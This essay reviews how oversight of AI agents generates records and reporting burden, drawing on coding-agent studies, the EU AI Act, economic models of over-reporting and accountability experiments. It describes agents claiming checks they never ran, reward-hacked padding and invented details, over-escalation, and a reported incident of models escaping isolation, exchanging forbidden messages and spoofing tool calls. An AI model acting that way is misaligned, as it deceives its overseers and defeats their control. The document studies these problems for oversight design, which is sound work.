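# Defensive documentation and the reporting burden in overseeing AI agents

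## What AI agents are asked to record and who reads it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a file editor or a command line. The people who oversee agents usually cannot watch every step, so they ask for records such as a log of the actions, reasons for the choices, readable reasoning and a final summary. The reporting burden is the time and attention spent producing and reading those records. It falls on the agent, which must write some of them, and on the reviewer, who reads them or answers the agent's requests for permission. Much of what researchers know about agents' records comes from software development, where agents already do a large share of the work. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it (cited in Kainan and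 Hershman, 2026, *Agentic process evidence*).

### One task and the records it leaves

Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, propose a format for agent records and illustrate it with an invented example. A developer wants to limit how fast requests can arrive at the web address where a company takes orders. The developer asks the agent to check the company's guidelines and then add a "token bucket", a standard limiter in which each request uses up a token and tokens refill at a fixed rate. The agent uses tools to read files, list the system's routes and write a new file of code. It finishes about twenty minutes after being asked, and its closing message is one line: "Added a token bucket on POST /api/orders."

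That line covers half of the request. To find out whether the agent opened the guidelines, the developer has to check the action log, where the software around the agent records its tool calls, including file reads. An entry there shows only that the file went into the agent's input, so somebody still has to read the new code to judge whether it follows the guidelines.

A real session can leave several other records. The agent may state a plan before it starts. It may also write a reasoning trace, which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer or action. The model's developer may show this trace in full, summarise it or hide it. If the settings require a person's permission for some kinds of action, the software stops and displays an approval prompt containing the proposed command. The closing message is a self-report, the agent's account of what it did and what resulted.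 Justifications, the agent's stated reasons for particular actions, can appear in any text it writes.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans, logs and self-reports across 5,851 real coding sessions. It checked the plans and self-reports against the logs because the agent writes plans and self-reports about its own behaviour but does not compose the logs. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem on GitHub, a site where developers share code. An agent there submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change with a description attached, and a reader cannot tell from it which files the agent read or whether it ran the tests.

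The lengths in this table come from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions; the averages for logs and self-reports follow from their totals.

| Record | Who writes it | Typical length | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | The agent | Often missing: 2,646 of 5,851 sessions had both a usable plan and a log | What the agent announced before acting |
| Reasoning trace | The agent, sometimes with a summary in its place | Median of 40 characters per passage, in the 11.5% of sessions that had any | What text came before an action, though not that it reflects the cause |
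| Approval prompt | The software, around a command the agent proposes; the reviewer answers | One action | That someone allowed or refused the action |
| Action log | The software | About 65 tool calls per session | Which tools ran, on what, with what result |
| Self-report | The agent | Just under four claims | What the agent told the user |

The sessions come from an early release of the collection described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The developers who contributed sessions all chose to install a logging tool, and most of them used Anthropic's Claude Code. Richards and colleagues found an average of 45.6 tool calls per session in a far larger collection, which comes almost entirely from GitHub's Copilot agent, so a log of several dozen calls seems ordinary for coding work. The figure for reasoning traces is less reliable. Forty characters is about half a line,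 which suggests that the software stored summaries, and more than a third of sessions in the later release of *SWE-chat* have traces. Self-reports are so short that they mention only about one action in eleven.

A company can also sign its logs cryptographically, as Kainan and Hershman recommend. A valid signature proves who produced the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the record is complete or accurate. It also does not stop anyone from deleting the file.

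### Who asks for them

Some demands for records come from the person who made the request. Baumann and colleagues attribute the appeal of the logging tool in their study to the searchable history it gives developers of every AI-assisted change. Users also react to plans. Handing over a finished plan makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the agent's last step in 14.7% of the cases where a user interrupted its work.

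The companies that build agents also add approval prompts. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it promised that the product "requests permission before taking actions of consequence". Passi and Singh, who studied the use of coding agents in a biology laboratory, object in *The Oversight Fallacy* that such promises make the user the safety mechanism without giving the user the means to do the job.

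Employers can also write their rules into a file that the agent loads at the start, and set the software to refuse certain tool calls. Kainan and Hershman propose a gate that would block new code from going live unless it came with a signed statement naming the accountable owner, the software that ran the agent and the result. A simple rule can only compare the statement's fields, so it can confirm that somebody entered a reviewer's name but not that the reviewer read anything. For questions that need more judgment, such as whether the agent kept to its task, they propose a second check that reads the logs. They describe the system's components but report no results from running it.

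### The EU AI Act

Four articles of the EU's AI Act deal directly with records and oversight. They apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, either because of a use listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, or because of a link to a regulated product under Annex I. An agent that adds a rate limit to an ordering system would ordinarily fall under neither annex.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (European Commission edition) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring both after the product reaches the market and by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Article 19 (artificialintelligenceact.eu copy) requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. *Article 26* (European Commission edition) sets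 the same minimum for deployers, who must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

*Article 14*, from the same European Commission site, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

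None of the four articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. The Omnibus did not change the wording of the four articles. It lists agents among the technologies that the bodies certifying high-risk systems may have to assess.

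The Act's log duties cover records that software makes, and these articles don't require an agent to explain itself in prose. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on compliance, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient because many serious failures come from confusion between people and the system over who was supposed to do or check what. If regulators agreed, they would also want records of what the reviewer did.

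### Training from preferences

Another demand comes from the way developers train models. A language model first learns to predict text. To make it more useful, its developer has it write two answers to the same prompt and asks a person, or another model, which is better. Many such choices go into training a reward model, a second model that learns to give each answer a score, so that the preferred answer of a pair usually scores higher. In the standard version, the gap between the scores r(A) and r(B) fixes the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

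P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

An answer that scores one point above its rival should therefore win about 73% of the time. The developer then has the language model write new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the language model from changing too much. Some developers skip the reward model and train on the choices directly, and others use scores from automatic tests, such as whether a program runs correctly.

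An agent's records depend heavily on what the grader can see. If raters in the rate-limiting task see only the closing message, a claim to have checked the guidelines earns the same score whether or not the agent opened the file. If raters tend to prefer the longer of two equally good answers, the reward model learns that preference, and the language model starts writing longer answers although nobody asked for them.

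In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest that poor oversight could perpetuate itself. Long use of automated systems wears down the skills and attention of the people overseeing them, and training on those people's feedback could then reinforce the poor oversight.

### Defensive documentation and performative compliance

Defensive documentation means records written to protect their author from blame or a low grade, whether or not they help the reader. Performative compliance means meeting the form of a requirement without the substance, for example by stating that a check took place when it did not. Organisations did this before they used AI agents. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes companies that have to document human oversight under Article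 26 and point to an organisational chart. IAPP thinks better evidence would be a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The companies apparently assume that the chart is enough, so performative compliance can happen without any intent to deceive.

The word "defensive" needs even more caution when applied to a model, because it suggests a person who fears a lawsuit or a bad review. Training can produce the same kind of text without any such fear. If messages that list many checks score well, and the grader cannot see whether the checks happened, training makes such messages more common. This incentive exists regardless of what goes on inside the model. A model might also represent the grader and write with the grader in mind, but that claim needs separate evidence.

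A demand for fuller reporting might make a report longer, less accurate, or more tailored to its reader, and these effects are easy to confuse. In the rate-limiting task, the one-line message might grow into a page that lists every file and command, all of it true but slower to read. Or the message might stay short and gain a claim about the guidelines that matches nothing in the log. It might instead lead with the passing tests, because reviewers at this company look for tests, and put the untested part last, in which case every word could be true and the length unchanged. These effects can work against each other, since a longer report is sometimes more accurate. They also require different measurements. Counting words detects growth, and comparing the report with the log catches false claims. Showing that the text is tailored to its reader takes an experiment that changes the reader while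 the work stays the same.

### The case for extensive records

None of this justifies keeping few records. Colleagues can question a human programmer whose change causes trouble, but as Kainan and Hershman point out, nobody is left to ask once an agent's session ends. The saved change does not name the model, tools or instructions behind it. A malicious instruction hidden in something the agent read can also alter the result without leaving any sign in the code. Records that linked each session to the change it produced would let a company find every change that an unsafe tool had touched.

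Investigators already depend on such records. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped isolation during a security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Kainan and Hershman, an independent review found that roughly 1,200 agents had been exchanging forbidden messages. It also found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so investigators cannot assume that every transcript is accurate.

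Accountability is another reason for keeping records, and it can benefit the reviewer. Passi and Singh worry that people who formally oversee agents end up taking the blame for failures that others helped cause. They want the organisations that deploy agents to secure access to incident records and an independent review.

Their fieldwork also includes a case in which the output did not reveal a fault. Biologists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated the averages for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. By luck, that fly's speed was close to the group's, so the answer fell within the permitted error and counted as correct. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. Mitchell and colleagues, whose paper shares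 an author with the fruit-fly study, argue more generally that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors.

One laboratory's example cannot establish how often this happens, but it does show that work done by the wrong procedure can pass a check on the answer. The example supports keeping records of the procedure much more than it supports asking the agent for longer explanations. Passi and Singh regard an agent's own narration as a poor substitute for a reliable audit.

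### Records to store and records to read

How much to record depends on whether and when someone has to read the record. The collection that Richards and colleagues assembled has 75.6 million log entries from 635,886 sessions. The entries alone take up 63 gigabytes, or about a tenth of a megabyte per session. Researchers search the entries, since nobody will read them from end to end, and a company investigating an incident would search its own logs in the same way. A long, complete log is better for searching than a short one, and until someone needs it, its owner pays for little beyond storage.

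These logs can take a long time to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked a trivia question about which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. A person would need about half an hour to read the log and check an answer of two city names.

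Someone who has to decide while the agent is still working needs something much smaller. In the fruit-fly laboratory, the lead researcher used a plot of the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates these legs, so if the two lines do not rise and fall in opposition, the researcher can see at a glance that something has gone wrong in the analysis. However, the plot can still look normal when a mistake shifts every label by one video frame.

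The AI Act likewise treats keeping records and overseeing the system as separate duties. A company could meet the six-month rule with logs that nobody reads, while Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system during use. Kainan and Hershman hope to connect the two by having software read the stored logs and call in a person only when a policy requires it. Unlike logs, approval prompts need an answer before the agent can continue. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who approve one prompt after another to keep the work moving and stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which researchers call approval fatigue.

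## Formal models of over-reporting and limited attention

The writer of a report decides its length, and someone else has to read it. Economists modelled this arrangement long before AI agents existed, using banks, teachers and building contractors as cases. Their models are simple enough to work through by hand and show which costs make records grow.

### The reporter's threshold

Suppose a reporter notices something that might be a problem, and let p be the chance that it is one. Writing an entry about it costs the reporter c. If the reporter stays silent and the problem is real, the reporter loses F. Silence therefore costs pF on average, and the reporter does better to write the entry whenever pF is larger than c, which is the same as

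p > c / F

With F = 100 and c = 1, the reporter writes up anything with more than a 1% chance of being a problem. If c falls to 0.01, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and the report fills with items that are up to 99.99% likely to be harmless. This happens because writing takes less effort, as it does when a language model produces the text, not because the reporter has become more timid.

That formula omits the reader's cost, r. Suppose each entry costs the reader 1, and a missed problem costs the organisation 100. The organisation gains from an entry only if p is above (c + r)/100. When c was 1, this threshold was 2%, compared with 1% for the reporter. When c is 0.01, it is 1.01%, about a hundred times the reporter's 0.01%. The reporter includes every entry with p between the two thresholds, although it costs more to read than it saves.

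DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same kind of ratio for an AI agent that can either act on its own prediction or escalate the decision to a person. They set the cost of escalating equal to the person's labour, so the formula includes the reader's time. If a wrong action costs four times as much as an escalation, the agent should escalate any decision with more than a 25% chance of error. An agent follows this rule only if somebody has trained or instructed it to.

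Both versions assume that the reader is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption in a model of agents that can pass a task up to a more senior model. Let q be the chance that the senior model succeeds, γ the penalty for asking and L the loss from an error. When the junior agent has no steps left to take, it should escalate if its own chance of error exceeds (1 − q) + γ/L. With γ = 1 and L = 100, the threshold is 6% if the senior model is right 95% of the time and 21% if it is right only 80% of the time. A less reliable reader should therefore receive fewer reports, which matters a good deal if the reports themselves make the reader less reliable.

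### Crying wolf in bank reporting

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models banks, which have to tell the government about transactions that look like money laundering. A bank knows more about its customers than it can fit into a short form, so in the model, the government learns only whether the bank filed a report.

The bank can pay m to monitor a transaction and receive a high or low warning signal. It can then pay c to file a report. The government decides how hard to investigate, depending on whether it has received a report. If the government proves laundering in a transaction that the bank did not report, it fines the bank F. The bank faces no penalty for reporting an innocent customer.

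In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 transactions are laundering, and the signal is right 90% of the time. The signal is then high for 90 laundering transactions and 90 innocent ones, so a bank that reports only high signals reports 180 transactions, half of them laundering. Of the 820 it does not report, 10 are laundering, or about 1.2%.

When the signal is low, the bank faces the same threshold as before, except that it pays the fine F only if the government investigates. It files if the 1.2% chance of guilt exceeds c/(IF), where I is the chance that an investigation uncovers the truth about an unreported transaction. If F is high enough, the bank files on all 1,000 transactions. The government then knows only that each one has a 10% chance of guilt, which it knew before the bank filed.

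Very low fines don't work either, because the bank then skips monitoring to save money. As fines rise from zero, prosecutions rise and then fall back to where they started. In the invented example, the government prosecutes about 4.5 times as many launderers when the bank reports selectively as when it reports everyone or no one. Takáts's 2011 journal version summarizes the result as "more reports can mean less information". Reporting everyone is the worst of the three outcomes for society, because the bank has also paid for monitoring and paperwork that provided no information.

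Takáts finds, counterintuitively, that the fine for failing to report should be lower when money laundering does more harm. The government investigates harder in that case, so a bank that fails to report is more likely to be caught, and the old fine would push it into reporting everything.

Takáts proposes charging the bank a fee for every report, so that it pays for making all the other reports less informative. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole without undermining the incentive. A fee also fixes a problem that no fine can. For the bank to monitor and still report selectively, monitoring must not cost too much compared with filing. With the invented numbers, it can cost at most 7.2 times as much (m = 7.2c). If filing becomes a hundred times cheaper and monitoring doesn't, any fine high enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report everything it sees.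 Takáts warned that technology would probably lower reporting costs in this way, and suggested raising the fee to compensate.

The model leaves out variation in report quality, which may matter in practice. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found that inspections led Italian banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones.

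### What a limited reader can catch

In Takáts's model, the government can investigate every transaction a little, but a person reviewing an agent's work usually has to skip some entries altogether. In another invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of which matter. The reviewer has time to read 60 entries and recognises 80% of the problems among them.

| What the agent flags | What the reviewer reads | Problems among those read | Expected catches |
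|---|---|---|---|
| 50 entries containing 8 problems | All 50 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 500 entries containing all 10 | 60 at random | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| The same 500, ranked so that half the problems are near the top | The first 60 | 5 | 4.0 |
| The same 500, ranked so that all the problems are near the top | The first 60 | 10 | 8.0 |

The long list contains more problems than the short one, but the reviewer catches about a seventh as many with it. The reviewer would have to read 400 of its entries, in random order, to catch as many as with the short list.

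If the list is ranked, the number of problems caught depends on how many are in the first 60 entries, regardless of the list's total length. A ranked list of 500 matches the short list when 8 problems are in those entries and beats it when 9 or 10 are. It also keeps the two problems that the short list leaves out, so an investigator could find them later. A long record is therefore harmful mainly when the reader has no good way to choose where to start.

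There is some evidence that the sorting matters in real systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%, probably because the second system's doubtful cases were easier to pick out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which sending selected cases to people detected roughly 15% more of the true problems than blanket oversight, at the same low rate of false alarms.

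But if the agent ranks the entries and the reviewer reads only the top ones, the agent's incentives affect the order of the list as well as its length. A separate program that ranked entries from the action log would avoid this if it could recognise risky actions.

### A reviewer who tires

The reviewer in that example is as attentive on the sixtieth entry as on the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who becomes less attentive as entries accumulate. A guard, software that sits between a coding agent and the computer, gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen score run automatically, and the rest go to the reviewer.

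Turan tested this on 125 actions, such as installing a package or deploying code, and deliberately chose many hard cases. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. The scoring deducts 50 points for letting an action from the last group run and 1 point for escalating a safe one. If the reviewer never tires, these penalties favour escalating almost everything, just as a high F and a low c do in the reporter's threshold.

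The simulation then makes the reviewer's reliability depend on ℓ, the number of actions already reviewed:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first C reviews. After that, reliability drops by two percentage points per review until it reaches a floor of 20%. A dangerous action can get through if the guard lets it run or a tired reviewer approves it. Escalating more actions reduces misses by the guard but increases misses by the reviewer. Safety therefore rises with the escalation rate up to a point and then falls, forming an inverted U.

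| Reviews before fatigue sets in (C) | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The safest settings still send the reviewer 80 or 90 of the 125 actions, so these results don't support letting agents act mostly without review. But two thirds of the test actions were dangerous by Turan's labels. The share is presumably far smaller in ordinary work, so the best escalation rate could be very different. The labels are also debatable. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately.

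The fatigue is simulated, not measured. Turan acknowledges that the inverted U follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that only a study of people could establish the curve. Turan took the idea from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which uses a different curve. Its simulated expert improves during a short warm-up, then declines along an S-shaped curve and recovers only between sessions. Neither curve allows for breaks during the work. In the paper's three example curves, accuracy levels off between 50% and 70%, well above Turan's 20%. A reviewer who still catches most problems when exhausted is worth asking more often, so the penalty for escalating everything would probably shrink.

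The order of the actions also matters. A reviewer working through a stored log could read the riskiest entries first, so extra low-risk entries wouldn't take attention away from them. A reviewer can't do this with approval prompts, because each trivial one uses up attention before anyone knows what the next will be.

### Effort that the grader cannot see

In the models so far, the work stays the same while the records change. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why rewarding records could make the work worse. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to drill basic skills and drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and clear writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving pupils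 the answers to a statewide test.

In their formal version, a worker divides one pool of attention between tasks, so more effort on one makes effort on the others harder. They apply it to a building contractor who can spend time on finishing punctually, which the homeowner can measure, or on care and good advice, which the homeowner can't. The job is worthless without some care. If the contract pays a bonus for punctuality, the contractor earns more for every hour moved from care to speed, and so puts all the effort into speed. If it pays a flat fee, the contractor is still willing to do a reasonable amount of work and has no reason to divide it badly. The best contract in this model therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

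The argument reverses when doing one task makes the other easier, because rewarding the visible task then also encourages the hidden one. This helps in deciding what to ask an agent for. An agent can write that the tests passed without running them, but the test program's own output is much easier to supply after running them. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. An action log similarly takes record-keeping away from the agent.

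Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the argument to AI. Their agent has a fixed budget of effort to spend on several aspects of quality, and the grader sees only some of them. The weight the agent gives to a visible aspect is a mixture of what the grader rewards and what the developer really wants:

weight = λ × (grader's reward) + (1 − λ) × (true value)

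The first term is zero for an aspect the grader can't see. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the grader influences the agent's behaviour. Suppose a thorough-looking report and a genuine check are each worth 1, but the grader rewards the report at 3 and can't see the check. With λ = 0.5, the agent gives the report a weight of 2 and the check a weight of 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent spends 16 times as much effort on the report as on the check, although an even split would be best.

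Wang and Huang argue that agents with many tools make this worse. Ten tools can be combined in 45 pairs, and each pair may go wrong in its own way, so the number of aspects worth checking grows faster than most evaluation budgets. They reject the reply that a single grader could judge the whole session, because the grader would still produce only one score. This rejection seems hasty, because a single score that fell whenever any aspect got worse would reward work on every aspect. The important question is therefore which failures affect the score.

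### Agents without careers or legal liability

Banks can be fined and contractors can lose bonuses, but an AI agent has no money or licence to lose, and a bad report usually changes nothing in the model that wrote it. If the threshold formula is applied literally, F is zero while the agent is working, and the formula predicts that the agent will report nothing.

Agents write reports because training has shaped what they write. In training, F becomes the drop in score when a grader notices an omission, and c becomes the drop in score from an extra entry. Here c can be negative, a case the economists had no reason to consider. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers that look diligent, an extra entry raises the score even when p is zero and there is nothing to report.

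Takáts's model also assumes that the bank can't report a transaction it hasn't monitored, because the form requires details. A language model can fill in such details without having checked anything. If the bank in the earlier example could do the same, selective reporting would continue only if monitoring cost less than 0.72c, instead of 7.2c. For an agent, running a test suite will often take far more work than writing a sentence about it. The easiest option is then performative compliance, in which the agent skips the check and claims to have done it.

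Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, give some idea of the incentives that training reward creates in place of liability. They trained small language models against different reward models and asked them about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. Language models trained on a reward model that gave higher scores to confident detail invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. Those trained on one that gave higher scores to displays of diligence invented much less, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up. Neither reward model checked facts. The language models had 1 to 2 billion parameters and answered single questions, so the experiment doesn't establish how often a large coding agent would misreport its work.

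The same experiments show that fines work differently in training, where a rare large fine that would influence a bank may have very little effect on a model. In the threshold formula, a 2% chance of losing 50 is as bad as a 20% chance of losing 5. Wang and colleagues audited answers at both rates, using two stronger reward models as the auditor, and then had other models compare the resulting answers with answers from before the training. Training with frequent small fines produced the preferred answer in 71.4% of comparisons. Rare large fines did so in 67.2%, barely above the 66.6% with no audits. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to a few heavily fined answers dominating the training updates.

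They also tried a penalty on length, which resembles Takáts's reporting fee. It shortened the answers but cut the win rate to 60.4%, lower than with no intervention. Takáts's fee applies to each report, and a bank that knows which transactions look suspicious can drop the weakest ones. A per-word penalty gives a model no guidance about what to leave out.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy threshold at which each of eight trained models switches from mostly escalating to mostly acting. They told the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked whether to act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini switched at about 53% accuracy. Two others had estimated thresholds above 100%, which means they tended to escalate even when the prediction was almost certainly right. Size did not predict the threshold, and models from the same family differed widely.

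Operators can shift these thresholds. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, that an error cost four times as much as an escalation, the share of correct choices rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%, but it reached 78.8% when the model could also reason at length first. Training the model to work out the expected cost explicitly raised the share to nearly 100%, including on a kind of decision it had not seen in training. These results depended on someone supplying the accuracy figure. Without it, the trained model had to produce its own estimates, and the share fell to about 84%.

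The multitask argument applies less well to AI agents because it assumes a fixed amount of effort. An agent that writes another page can often still run the tests, unless it is short of time or space in its context window. But even without a shortage, training can produce the same neglect of hidden checks because the score doesn't reward them. The fixed fee has no exact counterpart either. A developer could leave the self-report out of the grade, which would remove the reward for padding it. But while a contractor on a flat fee is happy to divide the work as the homeowner wishes, an ungraded report would depend on habits the model had picked up elsewhere in training.

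The reader's side of these models needs no such translation, because the reviewer with time for 60 entries and the reviewer who tires are both people. Neither result depends on why the agent or its guard sent so much to read.

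## Experiments on people who must justify their judgements

The formal models take the reporter's judgement as given and predict what the reporter will write down. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments on whether having to justify a judgement changes the judgement itself. They call the expectation of having to justify it "accountability". An agent told that a reviewer will want reasons is in a roughly similar position, so these experiments suggest what to look for in agents.

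### Writing before or after taking a position

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. They promised some participants complete confidentiality. They told the rest to expect a taped conversation in which they would have to justify their opinions to another participant. They described this other participant to some people as consistently liberal and to others as consistently conservative, and gave the remainder no description.

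The experiment also varied whether people wrote down their private thoughts on the issues before or after marking their positions on rating scales. Everyone who was going to have a conversation knew about it from the start, so the order determined only whether they had already taken a position when they wrote.

Trained coders scored the written thoughts for "integrative complexity" on a scale from 1 to 7. A text that considers only one side scores 1. A score of 3 requires at least two considerations, such as the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person, and a score of 5 requires some explanation of how they relate. The coders also labelled each thought liberal, conservative or neutral. The share belonging to the larger political side measures one-sidedness, and is 1 if every thought points the same way.

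| Order | Expected listener | Complexity (1–7) | One-sidedness (0–1) | Liberalism of stated position (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts first | None | 1.56 | 0.82 | 4.80 |
| Thoughts first | Views unknown | 2.05 | 0.75 | 4.68 |
| Thoughts first | Liberal | 1.66 | 0.82 | 5.49 |
| Thoughts first | Conservative | 1.76 | 0.74 | 4.37 |
| Position first | None | 1.64 | 0.86 | 4.64 |
| Position first | Views unknown | 1.39 | 0.88 | 4.50 |
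| Position first | Liberal | 1.32 | 0.92 | 4.71 |
| Position first | Conservative | 1.47 | 0.90 | 4.67 |

People who knew the listener's views and wrote down their thoughts before stating a position shifted towards those views, by about 0.7 points when the listener was liberal and 0.4 when the listener was conservative. Tetlock calls this the acceptability heuristic, meaning that people adopt the position their audience will accept most easily. The shift vanished when people had to state a position straight away, which suggests that it was not automatic and that they needed time to think about how the listener saw the issue. Adjusting for the thoughts they had written down reduced the shift but did not remove it, so part of it may have been a change only in what they were willing to say.

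When the listener's views were unknown, people who wrote first produced the most complex thoughts of any group. Tetlock and colleagues believe these people were engaging in preemptive self-criticism, anticipating objections from every direction. The improvement was modest, since an average of 2.05 is still closer to considering one point than to weighing two against each other.

After taking a position, people who were accountable, meaning they expected to justify their views to a listener, wrote simpler thoughts than people who expected no conversation. This is defensive bolstering, in which people look for reasons why they were right. Taking a position wasn't enough to cause it, because when nobody expected a conversation, thoughts were almost equally complex whether people wrote them before or after taking a position. The evidence that accountable people also wrote more one-sided thoughts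 is weaker. All three accountable groups scored higher on one-sidedness than the group whose answers were confidential, but the difference was statistically significant only for the group expecting a liberal listener.

### When accountability improves judgement

Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, found a similar pattern across the wider literature. As *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) summarises it, judgement typically improves when people know before making a decision that they will have to justify it, but don't know what the audience wants to hear. If they know the audience's preference, they often settle for the option that is easiest to defend. If they learn only after deciding that they must justify the decision, they tend to rationalise it. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added that people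 need to respect the audience, and warned that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

Even under the favourable conditions, accountability helps only with certain mistakes. In Tetlock's earlier experiments, accountable people were less attached to their first impressions and less overconfident. Both errors come from considering too little evidence, and more careful thought can correct them. It may not help someone who already has too much information and needs to ignore most of it.

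Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked 160 undergraduates to predict a student's grades. Some learned only how many hours the student studied each week. Others also learned irrelevant facts, such as that the student was cheerful and played tennis a few times a month. Among participants who expected to justify their predictions in an interview, those given only the study hours predicted grades 0.62 points away from the university average of 3.0. The irrelevant facts cut this difference to 0.11. Among participants who expected no interview, the drop was smaller, from 0.58 to 0.32.

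The accountable participants tried hard to use all the information they had. One decided that a cheerful student must be superficial and would therefore do badly. When the extra facts were relevant, accountable participants made more extreme predictions than the others, so they weren't just being cautious. Accountability made them use more information without making them better at telling which information mattered. This is worrying for anyone reviewing agents, because a justification that mentions every detail in the file can look more careful than one that cites only the study hours.

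Accountability can also make people stick to a bad decision. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, in which decision-makers put the most additional money into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising professionals in a simulated meeting, accountability sometimes led people to emphasise information their own constituency would accept over the most accurate information.

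### Accountability for process and for outcome

People can be held accountable for how they made a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Asking an agent for its reasons is an example of the first, and judging its code only by whether the tests pass is an example of the second. Laboratory studies had mostly found that process accountability worked better, but they usually lasted a single session and used tasks with known answers.

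Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared process and outcome accountability over ten months in a forecasting tournament. They trained 1,850 people in good forecasting practice and randomly assigned them to be judged on process, outcome or an equal mixture of both. The forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before a certain date.

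The outcome group received Brier scores, which add up the squared errors across the possible answers. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2.

Half of the process score was based on behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating forecasts often and including links in written justifications. The other half came from fellow forecasters, who rated how useful the justifications were and how well they applied the training.

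| Judged on | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Share of readings after which a reader changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

A manager who ranked the groups by how persuasive their justifications were would have ranked them in reverse order of accuracy. Still, about 85% of the changes the justifications prompted made the reader's forecast more accurate, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written them. Process accountability therefore helped the readers, who changed their minds more often and usually for the better, even though the writers' own forecasts were worse.

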